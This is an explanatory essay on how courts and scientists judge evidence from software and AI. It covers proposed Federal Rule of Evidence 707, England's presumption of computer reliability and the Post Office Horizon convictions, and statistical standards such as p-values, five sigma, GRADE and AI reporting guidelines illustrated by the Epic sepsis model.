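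It is less clear what a judge should do when no expert can explain how a model reached its result. Under draft guidance in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025), courts should usually exclude such output, but validation studies showing a low error rate may overcome the problem. The legal scholars Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito would be stricter, arguing that a judge who accepts a neural network's "match" is accepting a conclusion without its method, which *Daubert* forbids. In reply, Feigenson and Carney cite the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or in one that has made 100 safe flights but has no explanation.

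A good test record can mislead, even though most people would choose the second aircraft. Jurs and DeVito describe a program that learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse photographs. The program would pass any test that used pictures from the same source. A test record is therefore a good substitute for an explanation only if the test cases closely resemble the case in court, and knowing which resemblances matter may require some understanding of the model.

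### Output without an expert

Rule 702 clearly applies only when an expert testifies. If a police officer who knows nothing about a facial recognition program reports its match, the remaining rules are much weaker. The side offering the match must authenticate it, which can mean showing that the process "produces an accurate result". But it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to reach that conclusion, even if the judge is not convinced. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion. However, several appeals courts have held that judges must assume the evidence is true when they assess its value, so doubts about reliability do not count.

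*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little authentication can require. A woman posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother to test it, and it arrived. She then posted it to her own address and tracked it to the home of Gafford, who was later convicted of delaying and embezzling mail. He objected that she could not explain how the device worked, but a federal appeals court held that her testimony was enough. One successful test is weak evidence of reliability. It may be acceptable for a device that only reports a location, but it would be far too little for a facial recognition match.

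The committee proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. The rule applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert witness and that evidence would be subject to Rule 702 if a person testified to it. A court could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers. Capra's memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules compares the rule to a road sign saying "Go Back", because it was meant to make parties call an expert.

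The public could comment from August 2025 until February 16, 2026. Of 59 comments on the rule, three supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Some critics feared it would exclude too much, while others feared it would let too much in.

The Department of Justice was in the first group. It argued that there were few examples of real harm, that judges could manage with existing rules, and that parties might need technical witnesses for security footage, toll records and file metadata. Lawyers for injured plaintiffs also worried about the cost. Capra answered that the rule covered only output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, which a security video would not. His reading is fair, but so many lawyers misread the text that the wording was clearly a problem.

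The Justice Department could point to *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case in which a court used the authentication rules to exclude decrypted messages because nobody could explain how European police had processed them. Capra thought the court had arguably stretched those rules to cover a question of reliability. The shortage of known failures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a court that never examines a program's reliability will rarely discover its errors.

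In the second group, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents corporate defendants, thought the text made it too easy to offer a machine's opinion without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union strongly supported having a rule, because prosecutors already use officers who cannot explain their tools, but it wanted the rule to require an expert. The Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups objected that Rule 702 was written for people and does not mention training data. Capra replied that Rule 702's general terms already cover biased data, and that under separate standards the same program could pass when an expert relied on it and fail when none did, or the reverse.

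On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman reported that it instead revised the draft for further study. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes machine-based systems that make decisions for "human-defined objectives", so it would probably cover even Michigan's simple logic trees.

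The committee also planned to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and hold a symposium (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. In August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the American Bar Association still opposed the rule as redundant. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the symposium, scheduled for October 2026, as a chance to reconsider whether the rule was needed. By that autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

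### Treating a machine's statement as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and courts would admit those that fit an existing exception. Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement, offered to prove what it asserts, and courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions. According to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), a witness usually cannot testify that another person named the defendant as the culprit, but no rule squarely prevents her from testifying that ChatGPT did.

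The committee had already considered hearsay a poor fit. The usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can do that with a program. But this could equally be a reason to exclude the program's statements. Andrea Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, groups machine output with the statements of absent witnesses, because cross-examination cannot expose the flaws in either. (Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, first suggested what became Rule 707.)

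The exceptions to the hearsay rule may be a bigger difficulty. One admits records an organisation routinely makes, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. If it applied to AI in the same way, an agency that stores thousands of fraud flags could argue that each one is a routine record, and the claimant would then have to show what was wrong with the program. Hearsay law would work well against a witness who had consulted a chatbot, but it might protect claimants less than Rule 702 would against an institution's own software.

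### The English presumption and the Post Office

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Under a 1984 statute, prosecutors once had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this burdensome and largely pointless, partly because it believed that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement with effect from April 2000, and courts then applied to computers an older presumption about mechanical devices.

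The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it, and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000.

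In December 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose what it knew about them. Those prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data, with no independent evidence that any money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

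A shortfall shown by Horizon could mean theft, an honest mistake or a software fault. Courts presumed that the software was working unless the defendant could produce evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The presumption was only a starting assumption, but it made barely admissible evidence look sufficient to convict.

The Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the presumption from January to April 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the consultation closed. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) presents one response, which applies England's hearsay statute to chatbots' opinions. Abolishing the presumption outright would raise the Justice Department's objection to Rule 707, since prosecutors might need a technician to introduce every text message. But limiting the reform to AI could miss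 failures like Horizon's, because Horizon was ordinary bookkeeping software that made no predictions.

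## How science decides that a result is established

A judge who asks whether anyone has tested a fraud-detection program may receive a study with a "statistically significant" result. In many fields, this means that the study's p-value was 0.05 or lower. This threshold is not a legal standard of proof, because a p-value doesn't measure what a court has to decide.

### What a p-value measures

Suppose half of the flags from an agency's old program are correct. The agency tries a new program, and 60 of its first 100 flags are correct. To find the p-value, a statistician assumes the new program is no better than the old one (the null hypothesis) and calculates how often luck alone would produce 60 or more correct flags. This would happen 2.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.028.

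This does not mean there is a 2.8% probability that the new program is no better. The calculation assumes that it is no better, so it can't show how likely that is. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values* introduces guidance that the American Statistical Association approved in 2016 to correct this and other common mistakes.

Another mistake is to treat a low p-value as a sign of a large effect. If 5,100 of the new program's first 10,000 flags were correct, the p-value would be 0.023, slightly lower than before, although the improvement would be one percentage point instead of ten.

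The 0.05 threshold for p-values is mostly a habit. Wasserstein and Lazar recount the statistician George Cobb's point that colleges teach it because scientists and journal editors use it, and that they use it because they learned it in college. Their paper advises against basing a scientific conclusion or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

### How many significant findings are true

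The share of significant findings that are true depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 80% power, meaning they detect 80% of real effects. With a threshold of 0.05, they also get a significant result for 5% of the 900 false hypotheses.

| | 0.05 | 0.005, with more data | 0.005, with the same data |
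|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses detected | 80 | 80 | about 50 |
| True hypotheses missed | 20 | 20 | about 50 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of significant findings that are true | 64% | 95% | about 92% |

More than a third of the findings in the first column are false. Some researchers have therefore proposed a significance threshold of 0.005 for new discoveries. The blog post *Let's Set Half a Percent as the Standard for Statistical Significance* quotes their estimate that studies would need about 70% more data to keep their power at 80%. Without the extra data, scientists would miss about half of the true effects.

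The post also quotes their evidence from projects that repeated published experiments. In psychology, 50% of findings with p-values below 0.005 were replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%. This is good evidence that findings with lower p-values tend to be more reliable, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right starting figure for either field.

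A stricter threshold gives little protection against selective reporting. If a researcher tests ten unrelated outcomes of a treatment that does nothing and publishes only the best result, the chance of getting a p-value below 0.005 is about 5%, the same as the old threshold allowed for a single test. A reader therefore needs to know how many tests the researcher ran.

By the same arithmetic, a statistically significant result can fall short of a legal standard of proof. The legal standard concerns how strongly the evidence supports a claim, whereas a p-value is the probability of such data if the claim were false. The hypothetical fraud program flags 5% of honest claims, so a flag has a p-value of 0.05 under the null hypothesis that the claimant is honest. An expert could call that statistically significant evidence of fraud. But where 2% of claims are fraudulent, only 27% of flags are right,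 well short of a preponderance. If the program flagged only 0.5% of honest claims, 79% of flags would be right.

### Five sigma in particle physics

Particle physicists look for new particles as bumps in their data. They measure how many standard deviations, or sigmas, a bump rises above what known processes would produce. By convention, they claim a discovery only at five sigma or more, which corresponds to a p-value of no more than 3 in 10 million (Lyons, 2013, *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*).

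The five-sigma convention comes from experience with false alarms. In the 1960s, the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that particle physics was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance produces a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists should have expected several false ones every year, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recounts. At five sigma, they would expect one about every 35 years.

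Physicists on two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider saw signs of a new particle at the same mass, one experiment at 3.9 sigma and the other at 3.4. The signal disappeared when they collected more data, according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019). Taken alone, a bump of 3.9 sigma has a p-value of about 1 in 20,000, but the physicists had looked in many places, so a bump that large was more likely to appear somewhere by chance.

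If an auditor compares a program's error rates across 100 separate groups of claimants, there is a 63% chance that at least one comparison will have a p-value below 0.01 even if the program treats every group alike. The auditor should therefore retest any group with such a low p-value on new claims before concluding that the program is biased.

*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives two reasons for five sigma besides multiple searches. The first is that physicists may underestimate the errors in their equipment. If these errors dominate and are twice as large as the physicists think, a four-sigma result is really a two-sigma one. The second is that some hypotheses are much less plausible than others before anyone sees the data. These considerations vary between experiments, so the paper concludes that one threshold should not apply to all of them.

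Physicists can also wait for more data, because a new particle will still be there to find later. If a regulator waited for five sigma before acting on evidence of false accusations, wrongly accused people would keep paying penalties in the meantime.

### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues as follows:

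1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner gives the example of a factory that tests samples of its products. The factory should demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be more serious. The same reasoning lets one derive a legal threshold from how serious each kind of error would be.

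Rudner also describes the 5% significance level as accepting a hypothesis by mistake one time in twenty. That is too optimistic, because in the example of 1,000 hypotheses, 45 of the 125 that scientists accept are false. But his argument doesn't depend on this figure, since somebody still has to choose the level.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejects the first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. If tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, that may be enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe will give the wrong answer for one of them. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and let the vet and the doctor weigh the consequences of being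 wrong.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admits that this is one of the most serious difficulties for the view. Another difficulty is that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

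Douglas (2000) makes a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists have to make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report, and those choices can also cause harm if they are wrong. Douglas's main example is a Dow Chemical study, published in 1978, in which rats received dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request voted on how to classify some of the growths because they could not agree.

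If a pathologist counts every borderline growth as harmless, the study will tend to understate the danger, and regulators may allow too much dioxin. Counting every borderline growth as cancer could lead to needlessly expensive rules. Normally, pathologists can avoid favouring either result by not knowing which animals received dioxin. But here the higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so pathologists could tell from the slides which animals had received them.

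Douglas thinks values should affect how much evidence scientists demand, but should not count as evidence themselves. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others still haven't refuted Jeffrey. In the dioxin case, for example, scientists could have published results under each way of counting and left regulators to choose. That works for one or two disputed choices, but a large study involves hundreds, and its readers will never hear about most of them.

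### Whether a system should give a verdict or a probability

Jeffrey's proposal suits software better than textbooks, because many programs calculate a score before they produce a verdict. An agency could use one score for several decisions. A 60% probability of fraud might justify a phone call, and perhaps a demand for repayment, but not a fourfold penalty. If the program only reports "fraud", whoever set its cut-off has made all three decisions at once.

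In medicine, reporting only the most likely diagnosis can hide a large risk. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest pain. A program gives a 52% probability that the cause is acid reflux or a similar stomach problem, 18% that it is muscle pain, and 30% that it is one of three dangerous conditions. Based on the most likely diagnosis alone, the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days seems to be 0.1%. Weighting the risk of each condition by its probability gives 5.6%, so sending the patient home could be a serious mistake.

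A verdict can also stay the same while the probability behind it changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested AI models that judge which of two responses is better, and added irrelevant cues, such as a change in the order of the responses. For four kinds of cue, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. Such a shift would matter to an agency whose cut-off was 75% or 91%. The probabilities were also useful for identifying unstable verdicts. Adding a cue changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60%, compared with 3% of those above 90%.

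Douglas's objection still applies to a program that outputs only probabilities, because someone has to choose its training data and decide what counts as fraud. If past investigators treated an unanswered form as proof of fraud, a model trained on their findings could predict those findings perfectly and still give honest people high scores. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, points out that modellers also decide how heavily to weight different errors during training. If they count each missed fraud as ten errors, the model's scores will usually be too high to read as probabilities until someone recalibrates them.

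Tests of AI systems carry inductive risk too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. Governments may give up on useful tools if researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, or rely on tools that don't work if researchers wrongly conclude the opposite.

A program should therefore usually report a probability, and the agency should set a separate, public threshold for each action. Verdicts are still useful when there are too many cases for people to read, but someone accountable should choose the acceptable error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a method that lets the user set a limit on wrong verdicts. It uses human-labelled examples to set how certain an AI judge must be to give a verdict rather than abstain.

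### GRADE's four levels of certainty

Medicine has a widely used method for judging a whole body of studies instead of a single p-value. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, has the endorsement of over 100 organisations, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. Reviewers start with a specific question, such as whether a drug prevents more deaths than a placebo, and rate the evidence on each important outcome:

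- **High:** they are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate.
- **Low:** it might be markedly different.
- **Very low:** it probably is markedly different.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons. The table applies these reasons to invented tests of a fraud-detection program.

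| Reason | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The study's design or conduct may distort its result | The people deciding which test claims were fraudulent could see the program's flags |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | The program misses 10% of fraud in one test and 40% in another |
| Indirectness | The studies differ from the question in people, treatment or outcome | The vendor tested the program on another state's claimants |
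| Imprecision | The range of plausible results is so wide that it includes different decisions | All eight flags checked were right, so the true share could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, and the agency needs 75% |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable studies may be missing | The vendor published two successful tests and won't say how many it ran |

Indirectness matters particularly with AI because agencies often buy programs that someone else tested. In medicine, reviewers usually don't lower the rating just because the patients were somewhat older or had other illnesses. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains that such differences seldom change a treatment's relative effect. That reasoning doesn't apply to the share of a program's flags that are correct, which can fall from 82% to 27% when fraud is rarer, even if the program works exactly as before.

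Humpherys and Jones give a similar example from breast imaging. A program assigns a scan a 70% probability of being "probably benign" and a 30% probability of being in a more suspicious category. Its developers built it at a clinic where 90% of such scans were "probably benign". At a clinic where only 60% are, the probabilities for the same scan should be 28% and 72%. The most likely category changes, and the estimated cancer risk rises from 2.5% to 4.6%.

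If the base rate is the only thing that has changed, and the new clinic knows its own rate, it can correct the probabilities with simple arithmetic. Other changes are harder to correct for. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from Covid-19. When the omicron variant became dominant, laboratory tests suggested that the antibodies no longer worked well. Guyatt and colleagues report that a guideline panel then treated the original trials as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. An old test of a fraud program could likewise lose its value if dishonest claimants changed their methods or the agency redesigned its forms.

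Evidence can also be indirect because of the outcome measured. Medical studies sometimes measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, instead of what matters to patients, such as strokes. Similarly, a test that counts overpayments provides indirect evidence about fraud.

Despite GRADE's preference for randomised trials, an agency does not need one to find out how often a program's accusations are wrong, because it can investigate a random sample of them. Similarly, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, accept a study of more than 97,000 people who had colonoscopies as good evidence of how often the procedure causes bleeding or a perforated bowel, because these events are rare without it. But to find out whether a program makes fewer mistakes than staff do, the agency needs a fair comparison. Under GRADE, the gap in reversal rates between Michigan's computer-only findings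 and those sent to an investigator would start as low-certainty evidence, because the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with.

Reviewers rate certainty before they make a recommendation, and the recommendation also depends on costs and on what patients value. This resembles the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted, except that the consequences of error also affect the certainty rating. To judge imprecision, reviewers ask whether the decision would differ between the two ends of the estimate's range, which requires some idea of what makes the treatment worthwhile. Similarly, if an agency needs its flags to be right only half the time, a range of 66% to 100% is precise enough.

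The ratings are also partly subjective. BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently, and review teams disagree about how many flaws make a study unreliable. But reviewers must give a reason each time they lower a rating, so a vendor or a claimant's lawyer can challenge a particular step. Reviewers also need to know how each study was done, so journals and researchers have developed reporting checklists.

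## Reporting standards for studies of AI systems

Readers can give a study less weight because of a flaw only if the paper includes enough detail for them to find it. A reporting guideline lists what authors should disclose about how they conducted a study. It sets no threshold for the results, so a paper could follow its guideline in full and report that a program is wrong half the time.

Medicine has several such guidelines for AI. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies that build or test a model for predicting patients' health. It stresses that the list doesn't prescribe how to build a model and is not a tool for judging quality. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, appeared in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The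 study protocol *AUDIT-AI* paraphrases its 40 items. For randomised trials, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to an existing guideline, CONSORT (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, 2020).

Outside medicine, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers 32 questions for any field that uses a machine learning model's performance as scientific evidence. It excludes routine commercial prediction, partly because a company can often check easily whether its predictions came true. That reasoning doesn't apply to a benefit agency that never investigates the claims its fraud program doesn't flag. A judge who asks for such a program's error rate under *Daubert* needs much the same facts as a doctor reading about a diagnostic test.

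### Data leakage

Validation means testing a model on cases that its developers did not use to build it. Leakage is a flaw in the data or the test that gives the model clues to the answer that won't be available in real use, which usually makes the model look better than it is.

The most obvious form of data leakage is having no separate test data. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes. Forty-five of them reported only how well the model fitted the data used to build it. A subtler mistake affected 21 papers on premature birth. The researchers had few examples of premature births, so they generated more from those before dividing the data into training and test sets. The test cases therefore closely resembled cases the model had already seen.

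An input can also reveal the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from patients' medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure. A fraud model would have the same fault if one of its inputs recorded that staff had already referred the claim to the fraud unit. Finally, the test cases may be easier than the real ones, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 22 papers that reported leakage, covering 17 fields and 294 affected studies. By May 2024, a running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. These counts are probably too low, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. They show that leakage is widespread, but not what share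 of all studies it affects, because the search was for papers that had found errors.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars, all with public code and data. Four claimed that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Only those four, all in leading journals, had errors, and all four had leakage. In three of them, correcting the errors completely removed the complex models' advantage.

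In the fourth, the advantage in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) say in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a preprint of the same work, that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", whose 21 questions ask them to argue that their study has no leakage. They report that the sheet would have exposed the errors in all four papers. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Kapoor and Narayanan already knew what the errors were.

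### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics. Doctors usually prescribe these once they suspect sepsis, so the warnings relied partly on doctors' existing suspicions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) recounts that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 when outside researchers tested it.

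Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. The study measured 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, so this time independent testing supported the developer's claims. Even so, when the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

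The study followed TRIPOD+AI, a guideline under which authors report how they handled missing data. Epic advises ignoring the new version's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because they are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases there, but only about 42% of all cases if the excluded patients count as missed. A reader who saw only the 60% would not know to ask about those patients. A warning might not have helped them much, however, since they were already ill.

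Under reporting guidelines, studies should also state their reference standard, which is whatever counts as the right answer in the study. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, then scored it against three definitions of sepsis.

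| Definition's main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model's scores were the same under each definition of the right answer. A vendor could truthfully report only the 0.94, but a hospital using another definition would then expect better performance than it would get. A fraud program's error rate would also depend on whether the right answer was defined as an overpayment, an investigator's finding or a decision upheld on appeal.

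The choice of population can also inflate a model's measured performance. In the Massachusetts study, the emergency department sent the patient home in 68% of visits, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC on the research definition was only 0.75. The overall figure was 0.89, in good part because it included people who were unlikely to have sepsis.

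It is still unclear how much the second version depends on doctors' suspicions. An order for a lactate test is often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before that order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues ran a similar check, with the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the cutoff, and found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

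An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. A program that flags 5% of 10,000 honest claimants could be flagging 4% of the 9,000 who speak English at home and 14% of the 1,000 who don't. TRIPOD+AI asks for results by key subgroup, with confidence intervals. CONSORT-AI asks authors to describe any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they did none, but only encourages them to compare groups.

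Wong and colleagues found no sign that the sepsis model worked unusually badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. Confidence intervals matter in these comparisons because some groups are small. In the Massachusetts study, the category "multiracial or other" had 36 sepsis cases under the research definition, and the confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.85 to 0.94.

### No failures in 300 trials

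Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should also justify their sample size. A large dataset may contain few cases of the outcome being predicted. One of the civil war papers reported an AUROC of 0.85, but its test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the models it was reported to outperform.

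A perfect test result needs a confidence interval too. Suppose a vendor runs a program on 300 claims and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

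Even with no failures in 300 trials, the program could still fail about 1% of the time, which would mean 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims. When a test produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. The vendor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

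The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the vendor ran the same 30 files ten times each, the test would amount to closer to 30 trials than 300, and the limit would be nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that the vendor did not adjust the program to fit the test. If the developers fixed each mistake and reran the same 300 claims until no mistakes were left, they would have used the test as training data, and the clean result would be very weak evidence of how the program handles new claims.

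Most importantly, the limit applies only to claims like the ones in the test. Suppose all 300 files were complete, but in use one file in five lacks the employer's reply, and the program fails on 10% of those. Its failure rate would then be at least 2%, twice the 1% limit. Testing another 3,000 complete files would make the limit more misleading, because it would fall to about 0.1% while the real rate stayed the same. Kapoor and colleagues warn that enlarging an unrepresentative sample narrows the confidence interval without reducing the bias. This is why TRIPOD+AI asks authors to identify differences between the data they used to build the model and the data they used to test it, and STARD-AI asks whether the data resemble the population the test is intended for.

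### Error bars and the meaning of a benchmark

Many machine learning studies omit error bars, which show the range of results that chance could easily produce. Nine of the 12 civil war papers compared models without any measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually test language models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. If the benchmark is small, differences due to chance can look real.

On the 110 questions with complete facts in the Stanford team's test on Colorado unemployment law, NotebookLM got 90% right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84%. With that many questions, a gap between two systems has to be about nine points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (somewhat less if one compares their answers question by question), so this six-point gap is not good evidence that NotebookLM was better. Stricter instructions raised Claude's rate of deferring on the 140 incomplete cases from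 8% to 44%, a change far too large to attribute to chance.

In Mohammadi's pilot, an instruction cut unsupported claims to zero, but there were only 30 cases. If each case counts as one trial, the true rate of unsupported claims could still be almost 10%.

Error bars don't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a study's outcome is usually a stand-in for something researchers can't observe directly, as school grades are for academic performance. They ask authors to say where the two might differ.

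In Wagner's study of abstention in language models, one classifier seemed almost perfect at detecting unanswerable questions, but much of its success came from how the questions were phrased, and it did far worse on real questions. Testing it on more questions of the original kind would only have made the misleading score more precise.

The Colorado test has a milder version of this problem, because nobody has yet shown that noticing a deleted fact predicts how well a system handles a vague or contradictory file.

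Checklists for machine learning research have tended not to cover such gaps. Kapoor and colleagues note that an earlier checklist had no question about which population a claim applied to, because researchers in the field often aim only to improve a benchmark score.

### Whether guidelines improve studies

Authors report most of what some guidelines ask for. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) examined 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI, and the median trial reported 90% of the items in the guideline. However, only 10 trials reported using CONSORT-AI, and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it, so it may have contributed little to this result. Authors often left out the version of the algorithm and whether others could access it. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the program that the trial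 tested.

Some evidence suggests that guidelines make reports more complete. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included their code and data. The organisers introduced a checklist the next year, and the figure rose to over 75%, although sharing was still optional. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* (2021) reports that studies of medical tests also became more complete in the years after the original STARD guideline. These are before-and-after comparisons, which start at low certainty under GRADE, and researchers may have been growing more open anyway. The comparisons also measure only what was disclosed, so they don't show that the studies themselves had fewer flaws.

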